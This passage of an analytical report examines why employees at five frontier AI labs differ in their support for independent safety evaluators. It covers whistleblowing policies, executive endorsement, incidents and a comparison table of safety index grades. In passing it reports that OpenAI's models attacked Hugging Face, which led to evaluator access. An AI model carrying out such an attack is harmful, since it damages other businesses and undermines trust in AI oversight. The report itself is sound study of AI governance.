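Hirschman's account suggests that people may complain more when leaving is difficult. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, and its British staff have tried to unionise. This fits Hirschman's account, but the staff organised over military contracts, and employees who speak out on one subject can stay silent on another.

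### What employees can change from inside

Studies of other technology workers suggest that support for ethics or safety often achieves little when the people who hold it lack power. Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, because of their own insecurity or their employer's incentives. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development struggled against launch schedules, targets that ethics work could not easily meet, and reorganisations that broke up their working relationships.

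Neither study was about evaluators, but frontier labs have had similar obstacles. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year before the company spread the team's work across several others. An evaluator who relied on one of those leaders for information would have had to find another source. Staff at such a lab could support outside scrutiny as much as Anthropic's staff do but achieve less of it.

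AIWI examined six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies and found that all had first tried to raise their concerns internally. This supports the idea that people usually speak up before they leave. But AIWI studied cases that became public, so its sample leaves out employees who persuaded a manager and had no need to go further.

### Executives' endorsement

OpenAI's staff signed Pacing the Frontier, which the company had helped to write, at a higher rate than the SB 1047 letter, which went against the company's position. This fits the expectation that employees speak up more when their chief executive agrees with them.

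Leaders' endorsement explains less at Google, where more staff signed the letter on military AI, which challenged their own leaders, than signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. Endorsement seems to matter most to people with mild opinions, while those who feel strongly enough will sign without it. Musk's agreement with Dario Amodei in September also drew no visible response from xAI's staff, though his three-word post gave them little to respond to.

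Staff can also influence executives. Some lab employees told The Irish Times that colleagues were urging their leaders to pause. A chief executive who keeps hearing this may endorse a petition because staff already support it.

### Commercial pressure

Competition could make labs less willing to spend time on evaluators. AIWI lists an April 2025 report that OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. But Anthropic, which was competing for the same customers, gave METR its deepest access in October 2026, a month before Anthropic's stock market listing.

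Commercial pressure is a weak explanation because it could make a lab either more or less supportive of independent evaluation. A company about to sell shares might want to avoid an embarrassing report, or it might welcome scrutiny to reassure investors. Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's November report are consistent with a wish to avoid embarrassment, but Sam McCandlish also gave a safety reason for them.

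The listing may have more effect in future. An evaluator inside a listed company can learn things that would move its share price, so lawyers have another reason to control when a report is published. Employees may also be more careful about what they say, but those who can sell their shares have less to lose by leaving. Google and Meta have been listed for many years and neither is known to have an embedded evaluator, but they differ from Anthropic in too many other ways for this to show that being listed is the cause.

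### Ties with evaluators and rules on secrets

Some safety staff know evaluators well or used to be evaluators themselves. These ties help explain which employees support evaluators, but they are less useful for explaining which companies do. OpenAI, for example, employed Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who both came from organisations that test models, but their ties do not seem to have made the company more open to evaluators, and it dismissed them both.

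Ties between staff and evaluators may also lead staff to support one evaluator and not others. If ties mattered most, Anthropic's safety staff should cooperate more readily with METR than with Accenture, even if both had the same access. Nobody has published a comparison.

Anthropic's confidentiality rules for METR and OpenAI's for Apollo can't have caused the difference in signing rates in July 2026, because both sets of rules date from that autumn. Such rules do affect what staff can safely say to an outsider.

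Older company practices might have contributed to the differences between labs. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team was tracing leaks with a special version of ChatGPT that could search staff emails, documents and Slack messages and compare them with news articles. Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Employees at both labs had reason to be careful, but a petition that contained no company secrets should not have worried them much.

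### Size and the share of safety staff

Company size seems to explain only part of the difference in signing rates. Rates should fall as headcount rises, because a large company has many employees who rarely think about AI risk, and Anthropic, the smallest of the three labs in Trask's count, had the highest rate. But Anthropic kept its lead while growing from roughly 500 people in 2024 to more than 5,500 in 2026. xAI is far smaller than Google or Meta, but none of its staff are known to have signed.

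The share of staff who work on safety would be a better test, because those people are the most likely to have an opinion on evaluators. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff their safety teams had, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams but gave no numbers. AIWI cites a report that xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had almost nobody whose job would include arguing for outside evaluators, which may explain its silence better than fear does.

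### Incidents and the law

Employees evidently react to accidents at other labs as well as their own, perhaps because they are building similar systems. A serious incident may therefore not increase support most at the lab where it happens. A week after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's staff signed the petition at three times the rate of OpenAI's. According to KJZZ, the attack also contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

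Incidents better explain what companies do. OpenAI invited METR in after the attack, with limits on what it could examine. After someone made unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, xAI published the instructions online, which did not require giving outsiders access to the company or its staff.

The law can't explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are headquartered in San Francisco. Laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 should make large labs more alike. Both protect some whistleblowers and provide for an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it.

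Location may still matter for Google DeepMind, whose head office is in London. California bars most clauses that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers there can leave more easily than those in countries that allow such clauses, though this doesn't determine what researchers think of evaluators.

The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which contains such protections, so a company's stance on one bill is a poor guide to its general attitude.

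### Whistleblowing policies and the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, publishes the most detailed comparison of company policies. For the 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. Institute staff separately scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The table compares these results with the overall grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July.

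| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, July 2025 | C+ | C | C− | D | D |
| Overall grade, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability, 2026 | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Whistleblowing policy, average score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protects reports that the company deceived evaluators or the public, or hid risks | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
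| Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered the 2026 questionnaire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The top three whistleblowing averages are too close to explain much. OpenAI's low score on reports of deception is more relevant to outside evaluation. In its questionnaire, the company did not indicate that its policy explicitly covered misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators. An OpenAI employee who knew that colleagues had misled METR might still be protected under another heading, such as a breach of the law or a credible safety concern, but would have to work out whether one applied. With full marks on this point, OpenAI would have had the highest average, about 5.8.

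A company can also score well on policy while discouraging dissent in other ways. Meta's average score is not far behind the leaders', but an emergency arbitration ruling forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from criticising the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her case wasn't about AI evaluation, but current staff can see how Meta enforces such agreements.

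None of the five labs scored above zero for regularly measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, so it is unclear how many employees use these systems or what happens to those who do. An insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A policy that bans only dismissal and demotion would do little to stop a manager from leaving someone out of meetings.

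Companies, not staff, answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute sends each company a link that colleagues can share, so a flattering answer may come from a lawyer or a policy team. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Even truthful answers about independent testing can need context. When the institute asked companies which independent organisations had tested their latest models, Meta's list included Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025. Google DeepMind named three testers and said it paid them regardless of their findings, but kept the final say over what its own reports included. Neither answer shows whether researchers at those labs wanted the testers to have more freedom.

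Missing information also lowers a company's score, since the Future of Life Institute gives zero where it finds nothing. xAI's whistleblowing score is based on answers from late 2025, when the company told the institute that its policy explicitly covered only violations of the law. By 2026 xAI had stopped answering the institute's questions. This is a sign of reluctance among xAI's leaders, but its engineers may not have known about the questionnaire.

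The overall grades put the labs in nearly the same order as the petition does, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which helped organise Pacing the Frontier. A lab where many staff share these concerns may do well on both measures without either one causing the other. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI dismissals and Anthropic's agreement with METR.

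### Differences in opinion and in freedom to express it

Staff at two labs could hold the same opinions about audits but sign petitions in very different numbers. In the anonymous GovAI survey, almost all lab employees supported third-party audits. The large gaps between labs appear in petitions and public statements, which employers may see. This suggests that staff differ less in whether they accept audits in principle than in how much they care about them and how safe they feel speaking publicly, though the survey was too small to settle the question.

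Staff at Google and Meta have protested openly about military contracts and workplace tracking. They have therefore probably stayed silent about evaluators more because they are uninterested or have nothing to complain about than because they are generally afraid to speak.

At OpenAI, employees' freedom to speak seems to have changed faster than their opinions. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers recall that they could previously disagree openly and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside safety organisations. They worried that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. If fewer OpenAI employees speak to evaluators in 2027 than in 2026, that would not show that they had stopped believing in evaluation.

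Anonymous leaks might reveal opinions that staff can't express openly. Of the 16 anonymous cases AIWI collected from the year to February 2026, six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. Five is a lot for a company of xAI's size, and it contrasts with the lack of xAI names on petitions. But AIWI found these cases through news reports, and journalists pay special attention to both companies. Many of the disclosures were also about problems other than independent safety evaluation, such as sexual images of children made with Grok.

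The institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 entries for the five labs cite no such survey. Results from each lab would show whether fear of raising concerns is more common at the labs with few signatures.

### Five labs and eight explanations

Five companies are too few to show which of these explanations is right. If each explanation were a simple yes-or-no trait, and a coin toss decided whether each lab had it, any given trait would have a 1 in 16 chance of separating Anthropic from the other four. With eight such traits, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. Someone who noticed that trait afterwards could easily mistake it for the cause.

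The explanations also overlap. Anthropic has founders who left OpenAI over safety, a chief executive who supports embedded evaluators, staff with ties to METR and a smaller workforce than its main rivals. Researchers cannot remove one of these factors to see whether support would change. Safety-minded founders probably hired people like themselves, who already knew evaluators and then encouraged the chief executive to invite them in. If so, hiring, ties to evaluators and the chief executive's support would be parts of a single process.

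Following one lab over time avoids some of these problems, because its history and many of its people stay the same. But between the SB 1047 letter and Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI's headcount grew about sixfold and its models attacked another business. The two documents also asked for different things, so it is not possible to say how much of the rise in OpenAI's signing rate came from executive endorsement.
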